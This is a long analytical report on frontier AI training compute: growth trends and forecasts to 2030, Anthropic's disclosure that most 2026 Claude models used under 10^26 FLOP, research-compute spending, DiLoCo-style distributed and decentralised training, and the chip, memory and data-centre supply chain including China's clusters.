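Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grew four- to fivefold a year from 2010 to 2024. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of leading clusters grew more slowly, by about 2.5-fold a year, through both more chips and better ones. Training runs also got about 20% longer each year. Faster clusters and longer runs together account for roughly threefold growth a year, so the rest must have come from other changes, such as using a larger share of each cluster for one run.

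World capacity has grown faster than the early clusters did. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*, reports that it has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Epoch AI estimates that the total was equivalent to about 20 million H100s by May 2026. But growth seems to have slowed. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the capacity added each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If additions keep growing at that rate, total capacity will eventually grow 2.5-fold a year too, so 2.5 is a better basis for forecasts than 3.3.

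The largest single sites have kept up with the faster trend. Epoch AI finds that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Colossus 1 had the equivalent of 100,000 H100s in September 2024, and Epoch AI projected that Colossus 2, in Tennessee, would reach 1.1 million in July 2026. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* still listed Colossus 2 as the world's largest in November. Meta's Prometheus and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, were due to reach about a million each in the autumn. These figures are H100 equivalents, so the number of physical chips is much lower.

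A site's capacity is only an upper limit on the size of a run, and companies rarely disclose how much of it they use. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is a partial exception. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote on X that OpenAI had trained it on more than 100,000 "Grace Blackwell NVLink72" (박, 2026, *젠슨 황 "GPU 40만개 추가 가동"…AI 인프라 더 커진다*). NVLink72 is a rack of 72 GPUs, but Huang almost certainly meant 100,000 individual GPUs, or about 1,400 racks. OpenAI's president called Astra the first model trained on 100,000 GPUs, according to a headline linked from 许's *黄仁勋：AGI已到来！OpenAI Astra背后是英伟达，40万张GPU即将上线*.

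That is six times as many GPUs as Meta used for Llama, and each can do about 2.5 times as much 16-bit arithmetic. If all of them had run for three months at 40% of peak speed, the training run would have used about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This matches fourfold annual growth from the largest known run of 2024, but the duration is a guess, so the match is weak evidence that the trend has continued. Huang added that another 400,000 GPUs would come online next, but gave no date or purpose.

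### Could runs reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030?

In 2024, Epoch AI asked whether fourfold annual growth could continue until 2030. This would take the largest run to about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 5,000 times the compute of Llama 3.1 405B. It estimated the largest run that each of several constraints would allow:

| Constraint | Largest run in 2030, FLOP |
|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several US sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
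| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Power was most likely to be the first constraint, followed by chips. Llama's cluster needed about 27 megawatts. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient by 2030, 8-bit arithmetic to double the efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. The power needed would then rise only about 200-fold, to around 6 gigawatts, nearly a third of the average power use of all US data centres in 2024.

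Two years later, power looks slightly less restrictive. The record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months, more slowly than the record for computing capacity. Computing capacity per watt has therefore grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year, faster than the 1.28 that Epoch AI assumed for chips.

Chip supply also looks sufficient. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP over 216 days, three times as long as Llama's, would need about 27 million H100s at the speed Meta measured, or perhaps half as many with 8-bit arithmetic. If world capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, it will equal nearly 800 million H100s by mid-2030, and the run would use 3% or 4% of that. If capacity only doubles each year, the run would use about 8%. For comparison, OpenAI was using 10% to 15% of world capacity for all its work at the end of 2025.

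Fitting the run into one site would be harder. The largest planned site in Epoch AI's data is Meta's Hyperion, with the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s in January 2028. From Colossus 2 to Hyperion, the largest site's capacity would grow about 2.2-fold a year, well below the recent trend. At that rate, the largest site would reach the equivalent of 28 million H100s around mid-2030, just enough for the run if the site did nothing else.

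The hardware for such a run therefore still seems feasible. But Epoch AI forecast only what would be possible, and said that an attempt depends on whether developers are willing to spend hundreds of billions of dollars. They might prefer to spend the money on something else.

### Anthropic's disclosure

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December 2026, reports the pre-training losses of Anthropic's models. Jared Kaplan, now the company's chief science officer, was the first author of the 2020 scaling study. He wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, counting reinforcement learning.

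That is at most 2.6 times the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B, a much weaker model from 2024, and about an eighth of what the trend predicts for the largest run of 2026. If Colossus 2 could run as a single machine at the efficiency Meta achieved, it would do 10²⁶ FLOP in under three days.

Kaplan's explanation is that most recent gains in capability have come from algorithmic progress, which means getting the same performance from less compute through better model designs, data or training methods. 机器之心 summarises him as arguing that a developer might even stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) quotes a similar view from Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who also worked on the 2018 study of batch sizes. He expects AI systems to do more of the algorithmic research, so progress could speed up even if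 training runs hardly grow.

Epoch AI finds that the best score on its capabilities index has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, while growth in new chip capacity slowed over roughly the same period. This acceleration coincided with the rise of reasoning models and greater use of reinforcement learning, so better methods are a more natural explanation than bigger clusters, although reinforcement learning also needs a lot of compute.

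Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, points out that the word "most" in the disclosure leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more compute. Nesov guesses about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for one of them and 1.5 × 10²⁷ for its planned successor. These are an outsider's estimates, but they are compatible with everything Anthropic has published. Anthropic also believes that it trains more efficiently than its competitors. If so, the competitors' runs may be larger.

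### Some better methods need more compute

Dividing progress into algorithms and compute also assumes that the two are independent. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains why they may not be. Many algorithmic improvements help much more in large runs than in small ones. In a hypothetical example, a mixture of experts saves 10% of the compute at 10²⁰ FLOP but makes training four times as efficient at 10²⁵. If a company discovers the method early and later uses it in much larger runs, the whole fourfold gain counts as algorithmic progress, even though most of it depended on the extra compute. The transformer may be another example, since parallel training matters most when there are many chips to train on.

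Davidson expects the distortion to be small in practice, because companies probably compare each new model with what their methods of a few months earlier would have achieved, and compute doesn't grow much in that time. In another invented example, a company finds its 2026 methods about three times as efficient as its 2025 methods when it tests both at 2026 scale, and 2.5 times as efficient at 2025 scale. If that is typical, most recent algorithmic progress would have happened without larger runs, and Kaplan's claim mostly holds. Davidson asks companies to publish the measurements that would settle the question.

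### Where the rest of the compute goes

Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. This is consistent with small training runs because a final run accounts for only a small part of a developer's chip use. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* estimates that the runs behind released models took 9.6% of what OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. The shares were 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. Experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs, so the final runs' share of the arithmetic is probably higher.

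Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025, out of total costs of about $9.7 billion, according to figures Epoch AI compiled from press reports. At $2 per GPU-hour and the speed Meta measured on H100s, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $140 million, so $4.1 billion would have paid for nearly 30 such runs.

Many separate experiments are also much easier to divide among chips than a single training run. Suppose a team has 100 ideas and needs 10²³ FLOP to test each. On 1,000 H100s, each test takes about three days, so running all 100 in turn takes most of a year. With 100,000 H100s, the team can run them all at once and finish in three days. The experiments are embarrassingly parallel, in Livermore Computing's terms, because they don't exchange gradients with each other. The critical batch size therefore limits each small run but not the number of runs, and the runs don't need to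 be in the same building.

Research also has steps that must happen in order, because the results of one round of experiments suggest what to try in the next. More chips let a team test more ideas per round, but they don't remove the need for successive rounds. Some ideas also have to be tested in large runs because their benefits don't appear in small ones.

More experiments are useful only if someone has ideas worth testing. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this:

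software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Under this formula, multiplying compute by ten with the same labour makes progress about 2.8 times as fast, and multiplying both by ten makes it ten times as fast. METR, an independent evaluator, had attributed 80% of a recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to help from AI. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers became more productive would have had a strong incentive to buy more research compute, and that accounting for this brings AI's share below 50%. The exponents are an assumption, though Tadepalli says the main result doesn't depend on them.

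Parallel experiments therefore reconcile Kaplan's two statements fairly well. Compute can drive progress by helping researchers find better algorithms, which then make the final run smaller. Parallelism still favours companies with more chips, but the chips needn't all work on one model.

### What forecasters should conclude

Forecasts of training compute no longer predict capability well. A model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP could be ordinary or one of the best of 2026. Small final training runs also don't imply that demand for chips will fall, since developers can use additional chips for experiments, reinforcement learning and serving customers.

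Large training runs can still be useful. The gains from better methods and more compute multiply, so a developer whose methods become three times as efficient can still gain from a run ten times as large. Whether it chooses the larger run depends on what else it could use the chips for. A larger model also costs more to run for every user, which is a reason to keep models small even when the developer can afford to train a bigger one.

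Epoch AI's figure of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is best read as an estimate of the largest training run that hardware could support in 2030. The actual largest run may well be much smaller. Total research compute is probably a better indicator of the pace of progress, and forecasters can estimate it from companies' spending even when the companies keep the size of their runs secret.

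## Does a training run have to happen in one place?

Experiments that exchange no data can run in different cities, but the chips in a single training run have to exchange gradients, so developers have usually put them all on one site. Large AI companies now want to spread a run across their own data centres, linked by dedicated fibre, and several start-ups want to pool chips that belong to many people and communicate over the ordinary internet. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* recommends calling the company version distributed and the pooled version decentralised. The two use similar methods, but a large company can buy faster links and far more chips.

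### How much data has to travel

Suppose several sites each hold a copy of a model with a trillion parameters. The chips at each site first add up their own gradients, so the sites exchange only one total each, which takes up 2 terabytes at 16 bits per number. In an all-reduce, each site receives nearly two numbers per parameter, or about 4 terabytes per step (2 if there are only two sites). Receiving 4 terabytes at 100 gigabits per second takes 320 seconds. Meta's steps on its largest clusters take about 20 seconds, so sites connected at this speed would spend 94% of their time waiting.

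A company can solve this by buying more bandwidth. One pair of modern optical fibres can carry tens of terabits per second, and at 16 terabits per second the exchange takes two seconds. Distance adds little, since light crosses 4,000 kilometres of fibre in about 20 milliseconds. That delay would be a serious problem for tensor parallelism, though, because Llama 3.1 405B needs 504 exchanges in sequence for each group of examples, which would add ten seconds of waiting. So it is best to keep each copy of the model within one site and send only gradients between sites.

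The alternative is for the sites to exchange less often. If they exchange once every 500 steps, the 320 seconds average out to 0.64 seconds per step, and waiting falls to 3% of the time. But the copies of the model diverge between exchanges, so the calculation is no longer the same as training in one place, and the model might turn out worse.

### Training apart and merging

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, proposed the method that most later work builds on. All the groups of chips start with the same weights. Each group trains on its own share of the data for many steps, using AdamW as usual, and then works out how far its weights have moved. The groups average these movements:

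average change = sum over groups of (old shared weights − group's new weights) / number of groups

An outer optimiser updates the old shared weights, using this average in place of a gradient. Every group then continues training from the updated weights.

For example, a weight might start at 1.00 and end at 0.90, 0.94, 0.88 and 0.96 in four groups. It falls by 0.08 on average, so averaging the copies would set it to 0.92. DiLoCo's outer update also has momentum, a fading total of earlier changes. If the groups lower the weight in round after round, the total builds up and the updates get larger, but if they alternate between lowering and raising it, the changes mostly cancel.

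With eight groups, DiLoCo matched fully synchronous training while communicating 500 times less. It also worked well when the groups had different kinds of data and when groups dropped out or joined during the run.

### Smoothing out the traffic

DiLoCo reduces the average traffic but not the peak, because all the weights still cross the link at once while the chips wait. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with three changes. The groups exchange a few layers at a time on a staggered schedule. They keep training while the data travels and blend in the result when it arrives. They send each number in 4 bits instead of 16, but add the numbers up at 32 bits.

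The team trained a model with a billion parameters on 250 billion tokens, using two groups that exchanged each layer every 100 steps. The final loss was 2.45, the same as with ordinary data parallelism, but the groups exchanged 11 terabytes instead of 4,418. This is a 400-fold reduction, because they exchanged data a hundredth as often and used a quarter as many bits each time. The team estimated that the run would take about 9 hours over a one-gigabit-per-second link, compared with more than six weeks for ordinary data parallelism.

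With the same settings, each site training the trillion-parameter model would receive about 10 gigabytes per step. If a step takes 20 seconds, each site needs only 4 gigabits per second of bandwidth to receive it.

The three changes may depend on each other. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) tested overlapping by itself on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, without splitting the weights into fragments. Training broke down after about 900 steps with one group of settings and about 500 with another.

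### What splitting costs in quality

Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, measured how DiLoCo's results change with the size of the model. They tuned the settings separately for models with up to 2.4 billion parameters, then used the trends to choose settings for two larger ones. The groups exchanged every 30 steps. The table gives the final loss compared with ordinary data parallelism, where a plus sign means DiLoCo did worse:

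| Parameters | Two groups | Four groups | Eight groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | −0.2% | +0.2% | Not reported |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | Not reported |

Two groups working apart can do better than one working together because the outer update helps by itself. It lowered the loss by up to 0.4% even with a single group and no splitting. Compared with a single group that also used the outer update, eight groups had a 1.5% higher loss at 2.4 billion parameters, so splitting still does some harm.

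Small differences in loss can also represent a lot of compute. In the fits by Charles and colleagues, ordinary training would reach a 1.1% higher loss with a model about 11% smaller. Training that smaller model on 20 tokens per parameter takes about a fifth less compute, so splitting the run eight ways wasted roughly a fifth of the arithmetic. A company with no other way to use its chips together might accept that waste.

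The penalty shrank steadily as models grew to 2.4 billion parameters, but with four groups it was no smaller at 10 billion than at 2.4 billion. The largest of these runs used about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, roughly 1/3,000 of the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B. Any claim that DiLoCo matches ordinary training at the frontier is therefore still an extrapolation.

### Groups that do not wait for each other

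In Streaming DiLoCo, a slow or broken group still delays the others at every exchange. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* removes this constraint. Each group trains at its own pace and sends fragments of its weights to a central program, which runs on ordinary processors. The program can update a fragment after only one group replies, but it waits briefly for others if there is time to spare. Groups that have processed more text count for more in the average.

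Google tested the method on a mixture of faster and slower TPUs. When the program waited for every group, the chips did useful work only 84% of the time. When it went ahead after the first reply, the chips were always busy, but the average score fell from 54.4 to 51.4 on text tests and from 37.6 to 25.7 on image tests. Adding the short wait kept the chips busy and raised the scores to 55.3 and 37.0.

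Google also trained a 12-billion-parameter model on eight groups of chips in four regions of the United States. The links between the regions carried 2 to 5 gigabits per second, according to *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), Google's announcement of the work. The run went about as fast as one with all the chips in the same data centre. Ordinary data parallelism over the same links was more than 10 to 20 times slower, but the researchers call this comparison "somewhat contrived" because a company planning a large run would reserve more bandwidth.

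The paper reports only the speed of the 12-billion-parameter run. It compares quality on smaller models, each trained with eight groups:

| Parameters | Text tests, ordinary | Text tests, Decoupled DiLoCo | Image tests, ordinary | Image tests, Decoupled DiLoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 55.1 | 54.4 | 38.2 | 37.6 |
| 5 billion | 62.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 | 47.2 |
| 9 billion | 67.8 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 55.3 |

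With Decoupled DiLoCo, the two larger models did about as well on text as with ordinary training, but all three did slightly worse on images. The difference on images disappeared when Google trained the 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens instead of 72 billion. Some of these differences are probably due to chance. After further training, for instance, the model trained with Decoupled DiLoCo scored 12 points higher than the ordinary one on a mathematics test and 3 points lower on a test of general knowledge.

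Independent groups also limit the damage from broken chips, which could be useful even within one site. Google simulated 1.2 million chips that each fail about once a year. Eight groups did useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for a single synchronous run that can continue without its failed parts. In its announcement, Google instead compares the 88% with 27%, the result for a run that has to stop at every failure.

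### Why companies link their data centres

Electricity is the main reason to use several sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* puts the power needed for the largest runs of 2025 at well over 100 megawatts, and cites projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. Getting that much power and the permits for it in one place is hard, but several smaller sites can each draw on a different part of the grid. By Epoch AI's estimates, the largest run that power would allow in 2030 is two to seven times as large across several US sites as on one campus.

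OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres and Google did the same with Gemini 1.5, though neither company has disclosed how far apart the data centres were. By late 2026 there was a market for network equipment to support this kind of training. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026) describes "scale-across" networks, which Google, Cisco and Marvell are developing to join data centres in different regions. *OCP Summit 2026* (Sunkad and Baldonado, 2026) presents Meta's equipment for such networks, along with a switch that handles 102.4 terabits per second. At that speed, a switch could pass on the 4 terabytes in the earlier example in about a third of a second.

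Smaller companies are doing this too. According to *Scale-across AI*, a case study by the network supplier DriveNets, the cloud company WhiteFiber joined two data centres 83 kilometres apart into one cluster. Light travels that distance through optical fibre in about 0.4 milliseconds.

A fast network between sites can serve purposes other than a shared training run, such as moving data, or running experiments and generating rollouts wherever chips are free, so its existence does not prove that any single run spans the sites. Whether runs need several sites depends on how large they become. One large site is more than enough for most of Anthropic's 2026 models, but for a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, using several sites could be the easiest way to get enough power.

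### The largest runs over the internet

In late 2024, the start-ups Prime Intellect and Nous Research trained models with about 10 billion parameters using GPUs on different continents. Prime Intellect's chips synchronised only once every 38 minutes. Both models did worse on benchmarks than others of their size, but the start-ups were mainly trying to show that such runs were possible.

The largest internet-wide run so far is probably Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters that Lidin and colleagues described in March 2026. If they trained it on 20 tokens per parameter, it took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. The table compares that with the compute for three centralised runs or groups of runs:

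| Centralised training | Compute, FLOP | Multiple of Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | About 60 |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | Under 10²⁶ | Under 160 |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026), rough estimate | 8 × 10²⁶ | About 1,300 |

These multiples are uncertain because the number of tokens and the length of Astra's run are both assumptions. But even with 100 tokens per parameter, Covenant-72B would have used less than a 250th of the compute estimated for Astra.

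It is also unclear whether the gap is narrowing. The largest internet-trained models grew about sevenfold in parameters in roughly 16 months. If the amount of training data stayed the same, compute also grew sevenfold, which only keeps pace with frontier runs, whose compute grows four- to fivefold a year. If the data grew in proportion to the model, compute grew about 50-fold. Even at that rate, catching up with Astra's successors would take about five years, and two data points are weak evidence that the trend will last that long.

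### Could volunteers catch up?

One reason for optimism about decentralized training is the number of chips in the world. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, had about 280,000 GPUs at its peak. The estimate for Astra corresponds to about 250,000 H100s running for three months, a little over 1% of the world's AI computing capacity in May 2026. Low-communication methods have also improved quickly, making ordinary internet links much less of an obstacle than they were in 2023.

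Folding@home's tasks, however, were nearly independent and fitted on a home computer. In DiLoCo, every participant has to hold the whole model, so training a large one excludes anyone with only a gaming card. Storing each weight and Adam's two records for it at 32 bits each takes 12 bytes per parameter. A model with 72 billion parameters therefore needs 864 gigabytes, or eleven H100s with 80 gigabytes each. A model with a trillion parameters would need 150 H100s per participant.

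Toth and Oprisa (2026), in *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, try to avoid this by giving each participant only one block of the model, which learns from its own local objective. Their best small model had a loss of 1.36, compared with about 1.32 for ordinary training. But smaller blocks learned less well. After a short run, a model of about 12 layers had a loss of 2.20 when divided into three blocks and 2.73 when divided into twelve. The approach therefore has the same weakness as other kinds of local learning, and using smaller blocks to save memory makes it worse. Toth and Oprisa work for a start-up that is developing the method.

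In their simulations of slow or unreliable participants, the model did as well with a deadline loose enough for 86% of updates to arrive in time as it did when it waited for everyone, but each round took nearly five times as long as it would on a fast, reliable network. With tighter deadlines, quality fell sharply once fewer than about 60% of updates arrived. Google's tests with mixed hardware are more encouraging, but its slowest chips were only 18% behind the fastest before the researchers added artificial variation. Home computers differ much more in speed, and a public network also has to detect participants who send false updates.

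Batch size also limits how many participants a run can use. Beyond a certain size, a larger batch stops helping much, so adding participants leaves each with fewer tokens per step. DiLoCo loosens this limit but doesn't remove it. In the fits by Charles and colleagues, going from one group to eight roughly doubles the best total batch size, which leaves each group with a quarter as many tokens. Quality also fell as the number of groups rose. Ten thousand volunteers sharing a batch of 28 million tokens would get only 2,800 tokens each per step, so each update a volunteer made alone would use a few pages of text, and its gradient would be very noisy.

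Reinforcement learning suits scattered chips better. A participant can generate rollouts without exchanging gradients and send back only text. It still needs enough memory to run the model, and it has to download updated weights from time to time.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* expects large companies to stay ahead for a different reason: they can adopt any method that works for volunteers and apply it to far more chips. Funding also favours large companies. By mid-2025, the leading start-ups in the field had raised about $145 million in total, roughly the cost of renting enough H100s for one run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

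These obstacles are much smaller for a few organisations that each own a large cluster. Eight partners with about 32,000 H100s each could match the estimate for Astra in three months. Each cluster could easily hold the whole model, and DiLoCo has worked well with eight groups, at least for small models. An alliance of cloud companies or governments is therefore a more plausible rival to the largest developers than a crowd of volunteers is, and regulators who look only for very large sites could miss it.

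## Who holds the hardware for frontier training?

AI is concentrated among whoever can buy the most chips because training needs fast links between chips and a large amount of money, and few companies can make the hardware. Parallel training is commonly given as the cause, but parallelism alone would help small owners pool their machines, since work divided among thousands of chips could run on chips that belong to thousands of people.

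### How much each cause explains

Home computers lack the fast links that the largest runs need, but this doesn't explain why so few companies train the best models. At the speed Meta measured for Llama 3.1 405B, about 32,000 H100s could do 10²⁶ FLOP in three months, more than Anthropic used for most of its 2026 models. The world's AI chips in May 2026 would have filled about 600 clusters of that size. Renting one such cluster for three months would cost about $140 million, which many companies and governments could afford.

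Developing a frontier model costs far more than the final training run. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The $50 billion, about 360 times the rental cost above, pays for experiments and for serving users, whose payments help fund the next models. In the October issue of *The Epoch Brief*, Stewart (2026) put annualised revenue at $65 billion for Anthropic and $40 billion for OpenAI. Six leading Chinese companies together made about $11 billion a year from AI.

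The companies that build data centres spend even more. Brookings reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest a combined $650 billion in one year, while Alibaba planned to invest just over $53 billion over three years. The American companies' planned spending averages about nine times Alibaba's per year.

The narrow supply chain mainly affects how soon an American company with enough money can get chips and how much it pays for them. US export controls may prevent a Chinese company from buying the best chips at all. Money therefore probably explains most of the concentration among American companies, while the supply chain probably explains most of the gap between the United States and China. Fast links mainly set a minimum size for a useful cluster. These causes also reinforce each other, because the richest buyers can reserve scarce parts in advance.

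### The supply chain

NVIDIA's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, and Google's and Amazon's provide much of the rest, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. All three companies rely on Taiwan's TSMC, which makes almost every leading AI chip. Counterpoint Research found that, in the third quarter of 2026, TSMC took 75% of the revenue earned by companies that only make chips for others. Samsung's foundry business took 6% and China's SMIC 5%. These figures cover all kinds of chips, so they understate TSMC's share of AI chip manufacturing.

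TSMC may face competition. Intel and Samsung both brought 2-nanometre chips to market before TSMC did (TechInsights, *McClean Report May 2026*, 2026), but those chips were for laptops and phones.

TSMC in turn depends on ASML, a Dutch company and the only maker of machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. SMIC cannot buy these machines, so it uses older ones that print with a longer wavelength and makes the finest layers in several passes, which slows production and raises costs. Epoch AI puts SMIC's best process in mass production at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process that NVIDIA uses for Rubin.

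An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips. TSMC mounts the stacks beside the processor on a base with thousands of tiny wires, a process called CoWoS. Only three companies make HBM in large quantities. SamMobile (2026) gives their shares in the second quarter of 2026 as 50% for SK Hynix, 33% for Samsung and 18% for Micron. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, has only begun to expand HBM production, although it already had 10% of the wider market for DRAM, the ordinary working memory in computers, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share*.

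Memory was the tightest stage in late 2026. Sean (2026) reports in *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short* that HBM takes three to four times as many silicon wafers as ordinary DRAM, and that the research firm TrendForce expects HBM's price to rise from $1.67 to $3.70 per gigabit in 2027. At those average prices, the cost of the 288 gigabytes on a Rubin GPU would rise from about $3,800 to $8,500. Memory makers had already settled much of their 2027 allocation by August, according to industry sources cited in *2027 memory capacity reportedly sold out as buyers quietly lock in supply* (Han, 2026).

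SK Hynix's chief executive expects 2027 to be the worst year of the memory shortage (Roach, 2026, *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage*). He benefits if customers hurry to buy, but Intel's chief executive, whose company mainly sells processors, also thinks 2027 could be worse than 2026 (Fan, 2026, *Intel CEO warns of 2027 memory crunch and tighter CPU supply*). Stronger evidence is that NVIDIA, the largest buyer of HBM, is reducing the memory specifications of its flagship GPU for 2027 because of cost and limited supply, according to Epoch AI.

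TSMC's capacity is probably the next tightest. *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* (Chen, 2026) described shortages in July of both TSMC's most advanced production and its CoWoS packaging. Zeng (2026) reports that TSMC has raised its monthly CoWoS target to 125,000 wafers.

Networking and power depend less on a few suppliers. NVIDIA builds its own switches, but companies such as Cisco and Marvell also sell equipment for AI clusters, and Google and Huawei have designed their own ways of linking chips. Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, rank China ahead in energy but find that the G7 countries and their partners dominate semiconductors and cloud computing. Companies also need chips to benefit from cheap electricity.

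### Who has the compute

Epoch AI used customs records and estimates of domestic production to find that 72% of the AI computing capacity added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The Chinese share includes chips made in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The remaining 18% or so went to other countries.

These figures count chips by location, but the companies using them may be based elsewhere. Beijing has told Chinese technology companies to limit NVIDIA hardware to their overseas operations, according to Tom's Hardware, so some of the capacity they use counts towards other countries. Smuggling also makes China's total uncertain. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. If the rest of the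 total is right, China had the equivalent of between 1.6 and 2.9 million H100s.

Ownership is also concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, Epoch AI estimates. Google alone owned about a quarter. But owners rent much of their capacity to others, and the leading developers had access to less than half of the world's total:

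| Developer | Estimated capacity at the end of 2025, in H100 equivalents |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million, mostly rented |
| Anthropic | At least 1 million, mostly rented |
| xAI | 600,000 to 700,000, mostly its own |
| Google DeepMind | Slightly under half of Google's 4 million in operation |
| Meta's frontier AI division | Perhaps half of Meta's 2.3 million |

The estimates for Google and Meta are especially rough, because both companies also use their chips for recommendations and advertising. Rental deals have since changed the ranking. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, which is equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2.

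OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20% of the world's capacity in operation. Epoch AI calculates that if two companies started with 20% and quadrupled their capacity each year while the world total tripled, they would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. They would then have little room to grow faster than chip production.

### China's clusters

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is probably one of the largest in China. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated its capacity from satellite images. They counted and measured the cooling units to estimate how much heat each building could remove, which indicates how much electricity its chips can use. Four buildings had enough cooling for 286 megawatts of computing equipment. Three appeared to be running, based on signs such as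 water vapour above a cooling tower and colour streaks from moving fans.

Cottier and Bye used Huawei's sales over time to estimate which chips were in its Horinger site. They estimated that it held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2 has about 14 times as much capacity as Horinger. Of the other Chinese sites they examined closely, only two were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028.

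Even so, Horinger is large enough for a serious training run. If its chips reached 40% of their peak speed, as Meta's did, they could do 10²⁶ FLOP in about five weeks. China's shortage is therefore more of a problem for other work, such as research and serving users, than for the final training run. OpenAI alone had nearly as much capacity at the end of 2025 as Epoch AI's median estimate for all of China, where many developers have to share that capacity. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) similarly argues that export controls affect a whole ecosystem more easily than a single training run.

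Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, has finished a much larger site, a one-gigawatt data centre for domestically made chips, and switched on part of it, according to a report covered by James (2026) in *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*. At Horinger's ratio of chips to power, a full gigawatt would support the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s. That is more than half of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026, so Z.ai will probably need a long time to fill the site, even if it also buys from other Chinese chip designers. James also reports that the company runs several clusters of 10,000 chips. If those chips are similar to the 910C, each cluster would do about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in three months, a little over half the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B.

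### Can more chips replace better ones?

Liao argues in *Do Not Underestimate Jensen Huang's Judgment* that Western analysts pay too much attention to individual Chinese chips and too little to the systems that connect them. Because training is parallel, many weaker chips can do the same arithmetic as fewer strong ones. On paper, Horinger's 113,000 chips match about 32,000 of NVIDIA's B300s.

Weaker chips are in some ways easier to keep busy. Huawei's Ascend 950DT can do 1,000 trillion FLOP/s on 8-bit numbers and move 4 terabytes per second to and from memory, so it needs 250 FLOP per byte to run at full speed, while Rubin needs 911. With 8-bit weights, that means processing at least 125 tokens at a time on the Ascend and 456 on Rubin. But matching one Rubin takes 17.5 Ascends, which together need about 2,200 tokens, nearly five times as many. A cluster of weaker chips therefore reaches the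 batch-size limit at a lower total speed. This is not yet a serious obstacle, because a batch of 28 million tokens could occupy about 220,000 Ascends without splitting any matrices, roughly twice the number of chips at Horinger.

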